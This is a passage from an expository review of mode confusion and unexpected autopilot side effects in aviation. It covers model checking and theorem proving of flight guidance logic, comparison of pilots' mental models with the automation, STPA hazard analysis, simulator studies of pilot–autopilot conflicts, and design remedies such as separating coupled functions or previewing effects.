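NuSMV gives one counterexample at a time, and the analyst has to recognise when several have the same cause. PVS shows all the unproved cases together, so a skilled user can see the pattern sooner. For this system, proofs in PVS usually took more effort than in NuSMV, although the finished proofs often ran faster.

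Some questions were possible only in PVS. Model checkers like NuSMV use temporal logic, a language for describing what happens along a sequence of steps. Joshi and colleagues wanted to know whether two different sets of modes could ever look the same to the pilot. This means comparing any two states s₁ and s₂, whether or not one can lead to the other:

if modes(s₁) ≠ modes(s₂), then display(s₁) ≠ display(s₂).

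They could not express this property in NuSMV's branching-time logic, but they expressed it in PVS and proved that it holds for their system. It holds even though the other pilot's flight director is hidden, because their definition of "modes" for this proof left out that flight director. A pilot told only that different modes always look different might wrongly conclude that the system hides nothing.

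The idea of learning from failed proofs goes back to an earlier project at NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins. In *A Formal Methods Approach to the Analysis of Mode Confusion*, Butler, Miller and colleagues tried to prove that the mode never changes without crew input. In one case where the proof failed, an overspeed with the flight director off turned the flight director on and put the system into roll and pitch modes. Their model was unfinished, so they expected a different vertical mode in the final version.

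Lüttgen and Carreno (1999), in *Analyzing Mode Confusion via Model Checking*, asked whether model checkers could do the same job with less labour than theorem proving. They modelled the flight guidance logic in three model checkers, Murphi, SMV and Spin, and could use each one to look for ignored inputs, inconsistent behaviour and indirect mode changes. They did not choose a best tool, because the three had complementary strengths. Murphi had the best language for describing the system, SMV included temporal logic, and Spin could animate the route to an error.

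### Comparing the machine with the pilot's model

The enumeration procedure produces E(s,a) but not K(s,a), the changes the operator expects, so reviewers have to judge which of the listed effects would surprise a pilot. Another approach is to describe the pilot's expectations as a second state machine, give both machines the same events and look for a point where they differ.

*An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) illustrates this with an incident from a NASA simulator study. The 22 airline crews who took part flew the DC-9 and the MD-88 on realistic missions lasting two hours. The researchers observed five cases in which an aircraft deviated from its altitude. Vertical modes are a sensible place to look for problems, since *Detecting Mode Confusion Through Formal Modeling and Analysis* (Miller and Potts, 1999) reports that 74 per cent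 of the errors in MIT's 184 mode-awareness incidents involved vertical navigation.

In this case, the crew had to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. Setting the new altitude armed the capture, so the autopilot would stop the climb there. As the MD-88 nears the selected altitude, its autopilot enters altitude capture mode and disarms the capture, apparently because the aircraft is already levelling off.

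| Event | Autopilot mode | Is the capture armed? | Will the aircraft stop at 5,000 feet? | What the captain could expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain sets 5,000 feet and a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | It will stop |
| At 4,000 feet, captain switches to a climb at constant airspeed | Airspeed | Yes | Yes | It will stop |
| Three seconds later, aircraft nears 5,000 feet | Altitude capture | No | Yes | It will stop |
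| A tenth of a second later, captain sets a climb of about 4,000 feet per minute | Vertical speed | No | No | It will climb faster, then stop |

The last input primarily makes the aircraft climb faster, but as a side effect it also cancels the levelling-off. If the captain had turned the same wheel four seconds earlier, the capture would have been armed and the aircraft would still have levelled off at 5,000 feet.

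The only sign of danger was that the word showing an armed capture had disappeared from the mode display. No pilot could have read and understood this in a tenth of a second. Even after the input, at 4,000 feet per minute, the aircraft needed only about 15 seconds to reach 5,000 feet.

As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He then pressed altitude hold, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. His explanation was wrong. The capture had armed correctly, but his own later input had cancelled the levelling-off. A pilot who believed his explanation might check more carefully next time that the capture had armed, but that check would not prevent a repeat.

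Rushby and colleagues first had to decide what a pilot might plausibly believe, so that they could compare the autopilot with those expectations. The mental model they chose has three states: the aircraft is holding its altitude, it has an altitude at which to stop, or it has no such altitude. In this model, the pitch mode controls how the aircraft climbs, and the capture controls whether the climb has a limit. Once armed, the capture stays in effect until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot disarms it.

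This model leaves out altitude capture mode. That may not be a fault, because a useful mental model omits details that the pilot can safely ignore. The comparison is meant to show whether the pilot can safely ignore altitude capture mode.

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, carried out the comparison in Murphi. He required the following to hold in every state:

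the pilot expects a capture if and only if the capture is armed or the autopilot is in altitude capture mode.

Murphi found a violation in 0.24 seconds. Its counterexample has three events: the pilot arms the capture, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot selects vertical speed. This is the same sequence as in the simulator, without the irrelevant details.

### What happened when researchers repaired the design

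Leveson and Palmer (1997) had already analysed the same case in *Designing automation to reduce operator errors*. They wrote a formal specification of the relevant parts of the autopilot and searched it by hand for features that tend to cause mode errors. They found the automatic change into altitude capture and its confusing interaction with the armed capture. Their method requires a list of suspicious features and a careful reader, but not a complete model of the pilot.

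They proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft was holding the selected altitude. Rushby put this repair into his model and ran Murphi again. The repair removed the original problem but introduced a new one. Suppose a pilot paused the climb at 3,000 feet by pressing altitude hold and then resumed it. The aircraft would still stop at 5,000 feet in the original model, but in the repaired version pressing altitude hold disarmed the capture, so the aircraft would climb past 5,000 feet.

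Rushby changed the design so that altitude hold would suspend the capture without cancelling it. The next run found another mismatch. A pilot could cancel an armed capture by pressing its button a second time, but if the aircraft had already begun levelling off, it would continue. Rushby then made the button do nothing during altitude capture, and Murphi found no more mismatches in the seven states the system could reach.

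This last result is weaker than it looks because Rushby blocked the button press in the pilot's model as well as in the autopilot. The analysis therefore no longer included a pilot who presses the button during altitude capture and expects it to work. Such a pilot could still be surprised, and could not tell from the three-state mental model why the button had no effect. Joshi and colleagues treat ignored commands like this as a possible source of mode confusion in their own right.

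Still, the repairs are the best evidence for the method in this example. Rushby already knew about the original incident when he wrote the model, so finding it again does not show that he would have found it beforehand. But the problem with altitude hold was also in Leveson and Palmer's specification, and they had not reported it. They had warned that their repair might violate other goals and that the designers would need to check it. Designers can do such checks quickly with a tool that repeats the whole search in under a second.

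Rushby also modelled a pilot who sometimes remembers the wrong state. Without help from the displays, this model produced many mismatches. He then added a light that was on exactly when the capture was armed, and assumed that the pilot looked at it before every action. With the light, the pilot had the right expectation after each input. This is a strong assumption, because the Boeing 747-400 pilots in the eye-tracking experiment described earlier often failed to verify even the modes they had selected themselves. The analysis shows that the light gives pilots enough information, but it doesn't show that they would use it.

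### What counts as a mismatch

Researchers disagree about how closely an operator's model has to match the machine. Rushby's condition is that the pilot must expect a capture if and only if there is one.

Bredereke and Lankenau (2002), in *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, require less. Let M be the behaviour that the operator expects and P the machine's behaviour as the operator perceives it. A trace is a sequence of events that can happen. A failure is a trace together with a set of events that the system may refuse to perform next. The operator is safe from surprise if

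traces(P) ⊆ traces(M) and failures(P) ⊆ failures(M).

Under the condition on traces, the machine never does anything the operator thought impossible, which rules out unmodelled side effects. The condition on failures covers expected effects that do not happen, because it means that the machine never refuses to do something the operator was counting on.

For example, a telephone caller who has just dialled expects either a ringing tone or an engaged tone. A telephone that itself starts to ring breaks the condition on traces, and one that stays silent breaks the condition on failures. Neither tone surprises the caller, who knows that either could come. This is why Bredereke and Lankenau do not require the two models to be identical.

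In *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, Bredereke and Lankenau (2004) count a mismatch as a mode confusion only if it matters for safety. They also separate what the machine does from what the operator perceives. They trace mode confusion to four causes: wrong knowledge of the system, wrong judgement about which parts of that knowledge matter for safety, faulty observation, and errors in keeping track of a correct model.

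The same article includes a small example in which the operator's model lacks one of the machine's four modes. The model stops matching the machine at the second input, but their outputs do not differ until the fourth. The operator can therefore see two correct predictions after the model has already failed. Woods and Sarter saw the same kind of delay in cockpits.

Bredereke and Lankenau suspect that other researchers insist on an exact match because of their tools. Many model checkers exist, but Bredereke and Lankenau knew of only one, FDR, that could check their one-way condition. They used it on a powered wheelchair that steers around obstacles by itself, and found and corrected several mode confusions.

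However, an operator who believes that the machine might do anything will never be surprised, so this model meets their condition for every machine, even though it would be useless for flying an aircraft. Bredereke and Lankenau recognise part of the problem, since they warn that an operator who has to keep many possible outcomes in mind can soon be overwhelmed.

Heymann and Degani (2007), in *Formal analysis and automatic generation of user interfaces*, start from the user's tasks. They consider an interface correct if its indications, together with the manuals and training, give users what they need to carry out the specified tasks. It should also be succinct, with no more information than those tasks require. An interface fails their test if it leaves a pilot thinking that anything could happen, because that pilot cannot reliably level off at 5,000 feet.

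To check for correctness, they run the machine and the user's model together and look for three kinds of combined state. In an error state, the user thinks the machine is doing one thing when it is doing another. In a blocking state, the machine can respond in a way that the user's model leaves out. In an augmenting state, the user's model includes a response that the machine will not make. For side effects, the blocking state is closest to E(s,a) ∖ K(s,a), and the augmenting state is closest to K(s,a) ∖ E(s,a).

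A display that shows enough detail for a simple task may not show enough for a demanding one. In the MD-88 example, pilots need to know about altitude capture mode only if they might change the climb near the selected altitude.

### Limits of the models

All of these results come from models, none of which is an exact copy of an aircraft in service. Joshi and colleagues analysed a representative flight guidance system, and Miller and Potts describe their earlier example as hypothetical but realistic. Rushby wrote that he had no idea whether his rules matched the real DC-9 or MD-88 autopilot. Their work shows that the methods can find side effects, but we cannot use it to estimate how many remain undiscovered in a certified autopilot.

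The models also leave things out to keep the analysis manageable. Rushby's model has no altitudes, only events such as "near" and "arrived", which can occur in a physically impossible order. This simplification is sensible when looking for errors, because if the looser model has no mismatch, a stricter version won't have one either. The analyst must still check that the sequence of events behind any mismatch could really happen.

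Other omissions from a model can hide a problem. In 1994 an Airbus A330 crashed at Toulouse on a test flight that included a simulated engine failure. The autopilot had unexpectedly entered a mode for acquiring an altitude, which lacked a pitch protection that all the other modes had. Butler and colleagues point out that a model of the mode changes alone could not reveal this inconsistency. It would also have to include the control laws, which determine how each mode flies the aircraft and involve continuous quantities that are harder to check exhaustively.

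Rushby argues that complete exploration of a simplified system generally finds more problems than partial exploration of the real one. Test pilots in a simulator behave more like airline pilots than a three-state model does, but they can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences. His evidence comes from computer hardware and communication protocols, where engineers routinely check models with tens of millions of states but do not need to model what a person believes.

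The operator's mental model is the hardest part to obtain. Bredereke and Lankenau note that mental models take a lot of work to extract and keep changing as people learn and forget. A model taken from a training manual is easier to write down, but it describes what pilots should believe. Rushby suggests simplifying the manual's rules in the ways Javaux studied, then checking whether the result still matches the machine. This could predict which conditions pilots will forget, such as the one for altitude hold on the glideslope, before any pilot has forgotten them.

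Rushby also answers the objection that nobody knows exactly what a pilot thinks. He argues that most reported surprises come from automation so badly designed that no plausible mental model could represent it accurately. If so, the analyst can find the problem with any reasonable model and does not need the pilot's exact one. This may well be true of the MD-88 autopilot, where almost any simple idea of a capture conflicts with what the autopilot did. The argument is less convincing for a side effect that some pilots know about and others don't, since the result will depend on which group the analyst models.

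Later work has extended the approach. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines model checking with simulation to find automation surprises early in design. *Marktoberdorf NATO Summer School 2016, Lecture 4* (Rushby, 2016) makes the same comparison of machine and mental model using newer model checkers that can handle quantities such as altitude, typically by limiting the number of steps they search.

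Even with better tools, engineers still need a model of the operator. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023), a review for Raytheon Technologies, covers the available models with future aircraft in mind, including single-pilot airliners. Engineers can model the machine because they are designing it, but Wang and Pinto found that models of people are not usually available in the same way. They are also considerably harder to build, because they have to account for psychological and social factors that are difficult to express formally.

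The enumeration procedure avoids this difficulty but leaves more work for the reviewers. A proof does not show that a side effect that removes an aircraft's protection against flying too slowly is more serious than one that clears some text from a screen. It also covers only the questions that someone thought to ask. Butler and colleagues identified more than 50 key properties of their flight guidance system, and found some of them only while trying to prove others. They warned that they could not guarantee that the list was complete or that they had stated every property correctly.

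## Tracing a side effect to an accident and testing it with operators

A full list of side effects can be very long, and many are harmless, so the designer has to work out which ones could contribute to an accident and which ones operators would miss. Analysts can trace a side effect to an accident on paper with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that Leveson developed at MIT. Researchers have to watch people use the system to find out whether operators would notice a side effect.

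### Working back from the accident

Many older methods of hazard analysis focus on failures. In a fault tree, for example, analysts start with an accident and work back to the failures that could combine to cause it. In *The Use of System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on Novel Tiltrotor Aircraft*, Basnight (2025) objects that fault trees leave out hazards that arise without a failure. She adds that lists of component failures generally omit or oversimplify software and people.

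*Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems* (Feary and Roth, 2014) cites a Boeing review of 75 fatal accidents to commercial jets between 2003 and 2012. In most of them, no major component had failed. These accidents had many causes besides automation, but they show that a search for broken parts can miss a lot. Such a search would also miss the side effect of a runway change on the A320, because the computer deletes the altitude limits by design.

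In STPA, analysts treat an accident as a loss of control and look for the commands, or missing commands, that could cause it. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) quotes the STPA handbook on the method's four steps. The runway change analysis below illustrates these steps and is not a published study of the A320.

1. **Define the purpose.** Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here, the loss is death or injury, and the hazard is that the aircraft flies too close to the ground or to another aircraft. The deleted limit is not itself the hazard, because an aircraft can fly safely without any stored limits.
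2. **Draw the control structure.** Air traffic controllers instruct the pilots, the pilots instruct the automation, and the automation moves the aircraft's control surfaces and engines. Information comes back through the instruments, the mode display, the route pages, radar and radio.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** Analysts take each command and ask when each of Leveson's four forms of unsafe control would lead to the hazard.
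4. **Identify loss scenarios.** Analysts explain how each unsafe control action could come about.

Applied to the pilot, the third step gives results like these:

| How the control is unsafe | What the pilot does |
|---|---|
| A required command is missing | Does not re-enter an altitude limit that still applies |
| A command is unsafe in the circumstances | Starts the programmed descent while the limit is missing |
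| A command comes at the wrong time | Levels the aircraft off after it has passed the limit |
| A command continues for too long | Lets the descent continue below the limit |

Each entry needs to state the circumstances. For example, letting a descent continue is normal and becomes unsafe only if the aircraft is about to pass a limit that still applies.

For the fourth step, analysts can look for a problem in each part of the control loop. Take the last row of the table:

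- The route page shows that the limit has gone, but the pilot expects to see it there and overlooks the gap.
- The display confirms the new runway, but nothing draws attention to the missing limit.
- The pilot types the limit in again, but the computer does not accept the entry.
- The computer stores the limit, but the aircraft is in open descent, a mode in which it ignores programmed limits.

The side effect is the main cause in the second scenario. The pilot believes that only the runway has changed and lets the descent continue, expecting the aircraft to level off at the limit, but the aircraft descends past it.

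Analysts should also ask why the pilot believed this. According to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), analysts commonly consider poor feedback, an inaccurate mental model, and errors or omissions in procedures and documents. All three could apply to the runway change.

The automation is also a controller. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains that each controller in the diagram has a process model and a control algorithm, the logic by which it chooses its actions. When the computer deletes a limit that still applies, it is itself taking an unsafe control action. Its control algorithm treats a new runway as a sign that the old limits are obsolete, and the computer has no information about whether the air traffic controllers still want the aircraft to observe them. The analysis therefore reveals two wrong process models,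 and a designer could prevent the accident by correcting either one.

### Adapting STPA to mode confusion and to people

Bishop and colleagues tailored STPA to systems in which people and computers share control, and applied it to the Boeing 777's autopilot. Basnight reproduces their general control structure, a version of the two-layer control loop in which the operator gets feedback both from the automation and directly from the process. Analysts can use this structure to compare the mode in the operator's process model with the mode in the automation's, and check whether any feedback would reveal a difference.

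This view of the 777 reveals a problem with its autothrottle's hold mode, in which the autothrottle stops controlling airspeed. Thomas (2020) points out in slides introducing STPA that the pilot flying had inadequate feedback about whether the autothrottle would leave hold. A pilot who noticed the mode would still have had to know what would end it, and the pilot of Asiana 214 was wrong about that.

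Bishop and colleagues present their 777 analysis as an example of how to identify and prevent inappropriate feedback and mode confusion. They published it ten years after the Asiana crash, when investigators had already described hold mode in detail. The example can therefore show how to represent a known problem, but it is weak evidence that analysts would have found the problem before the crash.

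Basnight also used CAST, a related method for analysing past accidents, to study a clear case of a harmful side effect. In December 2000, a hydraulic leak in a V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft with tilting rotors, set off a flight control alert. The crew pressed a reset button nine times to deal with the alert. Each time, the flight control computer reset the angle of the rotor blades to zero and changed the thrust. The aircraft crashed from 1,600 feet.

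The changes in blade angle and thrust were in E(s,a), the set of actual changes, but not in K(s,a), the set of expected changes. Pressing the button again was reasonable for a crew who expected it only to clear the alert. Basnight then applies STPA to a planned type of tiltrotor. She argues that STPA can be used early in development, whereas a detailed fault tree needs a completed design.

Standard STPA uses much the same model for a person as for a computer. France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, extended STPA to explain why an unsafe action may seem appropriate to the person taking it. They demonstrated the extension by applying it to how pilots control pitch when recovering from a stall, with scenarios from the 2009 crash of Air France 447.

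*STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016), a General Motors and MIT project, divides a person's process model into beliefs about the state of the process, its behaviour and the environment. It also separates how people update these beliefs from how they choose what to do. In the runway change, the pilot may correctly believe that the limit still applies (environment), but wrongly believe that it is stored (state) and that a new runway changes only the runway (behaviour). The pilot updates the model by checking the runway and then, given these beliefs, sensibly decides to leave the descent alone.

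The division helps with choosing a remedy. Telling the pilot to make better decisions would achieve little, because the decision follows from the beliefs.

Megan France's MIT thesis applies the method to four versions of automated parking, each with a different level of automation. She used it to compare how the designs would affect safety through the driver's behaviour. Designers can make this comparison before building all four versions, but the results are predictions about drivers and still need testing.

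### What the analysis depends on

The dangerous scenario was easy to find in the illustration above because the analysis started from the knowledge that a new runway deletes the limits. An analyst without this knowledge could still work out from the hazard that a pilot must not descend below a limit that applies, and then ask how a pilot could believe that a limit is stored when it is not. Perhaps nobody entered it, or something erased it. To find out, the analyst would have to search the specification for every input that can erase a limit, a search that STPA justifies but does not perform.

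The search can use enumeration by proof, described in the previous section. STPA can shorten it by identifying the variables that could contribute to the hazard. For example, a system with 100 inputs and 200 variables has 20,000 pairs to check, but only 500 if just five of the variables could contribute. This works only if the analyst chooses the right five, and an analyst who has never thought of the stored limits as something that can change might leave them out.

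The best evidence that analysts can find flaws they did not know about comes from a project for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes how experts from the FAA, NASA and other aviation bodies learned STPA and applied it to real systems that other teams had already assessed by the standard methods. The participants did not see the problems that had emerged in operation until after they had done their analysis. They had found real flaws, including some in human interactions, that the earlier teams had overlooked.

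This is a better test than reanalysing a famous accident, but it has weaknesses. The systems had already been analysed once, and a fresh team using the standard methods might also have found something new. The conclusions rest on surveys and evaluations by the participants, whose projects were limited in scope. Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook. Most participants thought STPA would have caught the Boeing 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice, but by then they could have known what those problems were.

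In *STPD*, Harel (2026) doubts that analysts can identify most hazardous scenarios during design. The number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the list of unsafe control actions can become too long to manage. He proposes extending STPA so that the system also checks, while running, that all its parts are following the same scenario.

One of his examples is a 2001 incident at Kandahar, Afghanistan. Someone replaced the battery in a GPS unit that held the coordinates of a Taliban target. The unit reset, and its own position replaced the target's. Designers could have found this side effect by ordinary analysis, since the reset follows a fixed rule. But they would first have had to count changing the battery as an input, and it is easy to think of it as maintenance.

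Thomas handles complexity by starting with a simple, abstract control structure and adding detail step by step. This keeps the analysis manageable, but abstraction can hide a side effect. If a single command in the diagram, "program the route", covers entering both a runway and an altitude limit, the analyst cannot see that one entry undoes the other until they break the command down far enough to separate the two.

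STPA also gives no probabilities, so it can't tell a designer with 50 scenarios and time to deal with ten which are most likely. Other methods do supply probabilities, but Feary and Roth describe several problems with them. Estimates of how often people will contribute to an accident are often too optimistic and lack good data, and risk charts reduce complicated situations to a few broad categories. Feary and Roth want analysts to search harder for dangerous combinations and to be slower to screen them out.

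One example is a Boeing 737 that crashed on its approach to Amsterdam in 2009. The captain's radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground, had failed. The crew knew this but did not realise that its false readings were going to the autothrottle, which reduced the thrust too much. The mode display showed them the same indication for this behaviour as for the behaviour they would have expected. The airline and Boeing both knew about the sensor fault, but Boeing did not consider it a safety hazard.

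Wang and Pinto describe work that treats human errors as probability distributions and uses model checking to calculate, for instance, whether the chance of a failure within a given time stays below a limit. The result depends on how accurate the distributions are, and there is no data on how often operators miss a side effect that nobody has discovered yet. It is therefore reasonable for analysts to leave out probabilities while they are looking for hazards. Leaving them out is harder to defend when analysts have to decide which hazards to fix, although they can still rank scenarios by severity.

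Two teams may also find different scenarios in the same system, and STPA's supporters give good reasons to expect this. Thomas and Van Houdt write that any safety analysis depends on the team's competence and that an STPA team typically needs an experienced facilitator. Harrington, in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), warns that analysts with little expertise in human factors may miss critical interactions. She offers a structured process to guide them and demonstrates it on over-the-counter laboratory tests in the United States.

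Better guidance should reduce the differences between teams' lists, but Harrington's demonstration doesn't measure how much independent teams would agree. Disagreement would matter most if a regulator took one team's list as proof that a design was safe. Two different lists are more useful than one to a designer looking for problems, as long as somebody checks both.

### Pilots flying the predicted conflicts

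Even a correct scenario contains a guess about what the operator will notice. Pizziol and colleagues tested such guesses by using a formal model to predict conflicts between pilots and an autopilot, then having pilots fly those scenarios in a simulator.

The researchers' Petri net has separate tokens for the autopilot's actual state and the pilot's picture of it. Some steps can happen only if the two tokens agree, so a mode change that the pilot misses can block a step. The researchers searched for these blocked steps because listing every possible mismatch by hand would hardly have been practical. In the autopilot they had designed, they found three automatic changes that were certain to block a step if the pilot missed them.

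Ten pilots from the staff of a French aerospace institute took part. They had between 55 and 12,000 flying hours, and up to 1,000 hours with automated flight decks. All knew they would face unusual situations. They had a 20-minute tutorial on the autopilot, had to recall its logic correctly at least twice, and then trained for an hour in the simulator. During training, they met the three situations, explained what the autopilot was doing and recovered from each one. The test flight lasted 15 minutes.

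- In the first conflict, air traffic control ordered an immediate level-off because of another aircraft 600 feet above. The aircraft was close to its maximum speed, so the autopilot began to climb to slow it down.
- In the second, a gust of strong wind briefly pushed the aircraft over its maximum speed just below its target altitude. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft kept climbing. The overspeed alarm suppressed the alarm for the disconnection.
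- In the third, the aircraft was descending when air traffic control asked for a higher speed. Near the maximum speed, the autopilot tried to climb, but the target altitude was below the aircraft. Because these settings were inconsistent, it levelled off.

| Conflict | Pilots who faced it | Noticed it | Resolved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb instead of level flight | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Autopilot disconnects near the target altitude | 10 | 10 | 7 |
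| Level flight instead of descent | 9 | 8 | 1 |

One pilot avoided the first conflict by slowing down in time, and another never reached the speed that would have triggered the third. The eight pilots who failed to resolve the first conflict all said afterwards that they had noticed neither the mode change nor the missed altitude, although the researchers had recorded one of them as reacting at the time. Only one pilot claimed to have understood what the autopilot did in the third conflict, and the others thought it had failed.

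In the formal model, the researchers had assumed that the pilot would miss all three changes. This was a good prediction for the first conflict but a poor one for the second, which every pilot noticed. The pilots explained that during the first conflict they were busy entering instructions from air traffic control. They said that during the second they were watching the altimeter because the aircraft was about to reach its target altitude, so they saw it go past. Analysts could not have learned this from the autopilot's logic.

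The third conflict shows that pilots can notice a change without understanding it. The pilots had learned both rules involved, one for high speed and one for inconsistent settings, but nearly all failed to combine them in flight. They thought the autopilot had failed, which could lead to further errors because a pilot who believes this will expect the autopilot to stay broken after the speed falls.

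All three conflicts were automatic mode changes, but in the first and third, the aircraft nearly reached its maximum speed because the pilots had been told to fly faster. Setting a higher speed and then finding that the aircraft has stopped descending is very similar to experiencing a delayed side effect.

The training makes the results more striking, because these pilots had explained the same behaviour aloud shortly before they missed it. Airline pilots would have more experience of automation but usually no warning that something odd would happen. The comparison between the conflicts is less reliable, because all the pilots faced them in the same order and the conflicts differed in workload and phase of flight as well as in the autopilot's behaviour.

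The experiment also lacked a comparison with mode changes that the model classed as harmless, so we can't tell whether the changes it flagged gave pilots more difficulty than others would have. The researchers counted their hypothesis as confirmed if some pilots failed to resolve a conflict, which is an easy standard to meet. They also say they can't guarantee that the model finds every conflict.

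### Why ordinary trials miss rare states

In this experiment, the researchers wrote the air traffic instructions to produce the states they wanted. An ordinary usability trial uses typical tasks, so a side effect that depends on a rare state may never occur.

Suppose an input has a dangerous side effect only during a particular ten seconds of an hour-long flight, and each pilot gives that input once, at a random moment. The chance of hitting the window on one flight is 10 ÷ 3,600, or about 0.28 per cent. With 20 pilots flying once each, the chance that at least one of them hits it is

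1 − (1 − 0.0028)²⁰ ≈ 5 per cent.

The researchers would need more than 1,000 flights for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the side effect at least once. Real inputs don't come at random moments, so the true number could be much higher or lower, but a trial of ordinary size could easily miss the side effect.

A trial can also miss a side effect that does occur. If the task is to change the runway, the researchers may end it once the pilot has entered the new runway correctly, before the missing limit affects the flight. They would have to continue until the limit mattered, or stop and ask the pilot which limits were still stored. That question may prompt the pilot to check, so it is best to ask it after recording what the pilot does unprompted.

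Good results from a small trial are weak evidence of safety. If all ten pilots had resolved a conflict, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Pizziol and colleagues note that a catastrophic event in aviation must have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour, which no simulator trial with people could demonstrate. Bad results are much more informative. Three of the ten pilots failed to resolve the conflict that all of them noticed, even though they only had to press the autopilot button.

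## Design choices: removing, showing, undoing or teaching the side effect

Once analysts have shown that a side effect could contribute to an accident, the designer has to decide whether to keep it. Leveson accepts that designers may have good reasons for a side effect, but says they must also consider the human errors it can cause. The benefit and the risk are hard to compare because saving a button press helps the crew on every flight, while the error may matter only once in many thousands of flights, when it could be fatal.

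Designers can reduce E(s,a), the set of changes an input produces, by separating the coupled functions or by letting one affect the other only in certain states. They can bring K(s,a), the set of changes the operator expects, closer to E(s,a) with previews, consistent rules and training. They can also have the system report the side effect afterwards and let the operator reverse it.

Separation relies least on the operator's memory and attention, and training relies on them most. In a related problem, maintenance workers often forget to put safety equipment back into service after a repair. Leveson recommends making that step a physical part of the repair, or designing the tools so that the omission is obvious, rather than telling workers to be careful.

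### Separating the functions

If selecting a heading on the A320 did not change the vertical mode, a pilot who expected only a new heading would be right. However, the pilot would need an extra input to change both modes. A pilot who forgot that input would be left with an unintended combination of modes, although a pilot would have selected each one.

Some functions have to stay coupled. The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), an advisory circular on autopilots, flight directors and autothrust, advises designers not to let pilots select incompatible functions, such as having the elevator and the engines both control airspeed. So if a pilot selects a mode in which the elevator controls airspeed, the software has to either change the thrust mode too or refuse the selection. Refusing avoids the side effect, but the pilot may not understand why the button did nothing.

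Removing a side effect can also surprise operators who rely on it. Rushby found this in his model of the MD-88 autopilot, where repairing one side effect meant that the aircraft no longer stopped at the selected altitude after a pause in the climb. The FAA reports that some pilots who moved between aircraft types have confused the go-around button with the autothrust disconnect button, because the two types had different designs and locations for them. Pilots could also carry over expectations about side effects, and an airline that flew both the old and new versions of an aircraft could have this problem for years.

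Leveson recommends keeping designs similar to what operators already know and avoiding gratuitous changes. This is a reason to remove a dangerous coupling early, before thousands of pilots have learned to work with it. It is a weaker reason to keep a coupling that most pilots have never noticed, since they can't be relying on it.

A smaller change leaves the coupling in place but makes its consequences harder to trigger by accident. At Strasbourg, the crew may have entered "33" for an angle of 3.3 degrees while the automation was in descent-rate mode. Leveson suggests requiring different entries, such as 3.3 for the angle and 3,300 for the rate. A crew mistaken about the mode would then type an entry that did not fit the actual mode, and the automation could reject it. This works only if the two formats never overlap, and it protects only that one entry. The crew would still be wrong about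 the mode until the rejection prompted them to check it.

### Limiting the coupling to certain states

If designers cannot remove a side effect, they can restrict it to the states where it is useful. For example, a runway change could delete only the limits that belong to the old approach and keep those that apply to both runways. The designer would have to add data and rules to distinguish the two kinds of limits.

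The restriction makes the side effect rarer, but operators then have fewer chances to learn about it. In the earlier calculation, the side effect occurred on 2 per cent of uses, and about 13 per cent of operators had not encountered it after 100 uses. If the designer cuts the rate to 0.5 per cent, the proportion rises to

(1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 61 per cent.

The average operator encounters the side effect a quarter as often, but is more likely to be completely surprised by it. The restriction is therefore worthwhile if it also makes the side effect less harmful, or if the operator can easily see which state the system is in.

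Leveson's distinction between consistency and determinism can help with this decision. Software is deterministic if it always responds the same way to the same input in the same state. An operator can still find it inconsistent if the same input has different results because of something they did not cause and may not know about. For example, a rule with many exceptions may seem arbitrary to a pilot even if its designer considers it precise.

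The FAA's *AC 25.1302-1* (2013), its general guidance on cockpit equipment, similarly advises that the action a pilot takes to arm or disengage an autopilot mode should not depend on which mode the system is in. Leveson adds that accidents happen most often during transitions between modes, particularly between normal and abnormal ones, so designers should apply stricter constraints there. One such constraint could be that no input has an extra effect during a transition. On the MD-88, this would have stopped a change in climb rate from cancelling the levelling-off.

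### Showing the effect and asking first

Designers can also show the operator what an action will change before it takes effect. The FAA's example is a temporary flight plan, which the crew can review before accepting. Leveson calls the general principle incremental control. The operator carries out a critical action in steps, as in the military sequence of arm, aim and fire, and can check the system's response and stop between steps.

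A preview prevents an unmodelled side effect only if it shows the side effect. For example, a prompt for a runway change needs to list the five limits the automation is about to delete, because "Change the runway?" only repeats what the pilot already knows. To produce that list, the software must compute E(s,a) for the current state and recompute it if the state changes before the pilot accepts.

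Previews take time, and crews may have little to spare during an approach. Leveson says that if part of a sequence cannot be completed in time, the system should either tell the operator or cancel the whole sequence. She warns, however, that interrupting a busy pilot with many messages can also be dangerous. Similarly, the FAA does not want so many guards and interlocks that a crew could not reliably shut down an engine in an emergency.

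Confirming can also become a habit. If a pilot sees the same prompt 50 times and needs to answer "no" only once, pressing "yes" without reading is usually the quickest way to get the right result. The FAA warns that crews may bypass protections that become a nuisance in daily use.

Leveson describes a factory where this happened. The designers expected its robots to be so reliable that people would rarely have to go in, so the only protection was to shut down the entire plant before anyone entered. But the robots needed help several times a shift, and shutting down lost too much production. Workers got into the habit of going in with the power on, and one of them was killed. The case shows how a protection can fail when people need to get past it many times a day, although nobody ignored a confirmation here. It doesn't show how many prompts pilots will read before they stop paying attention.

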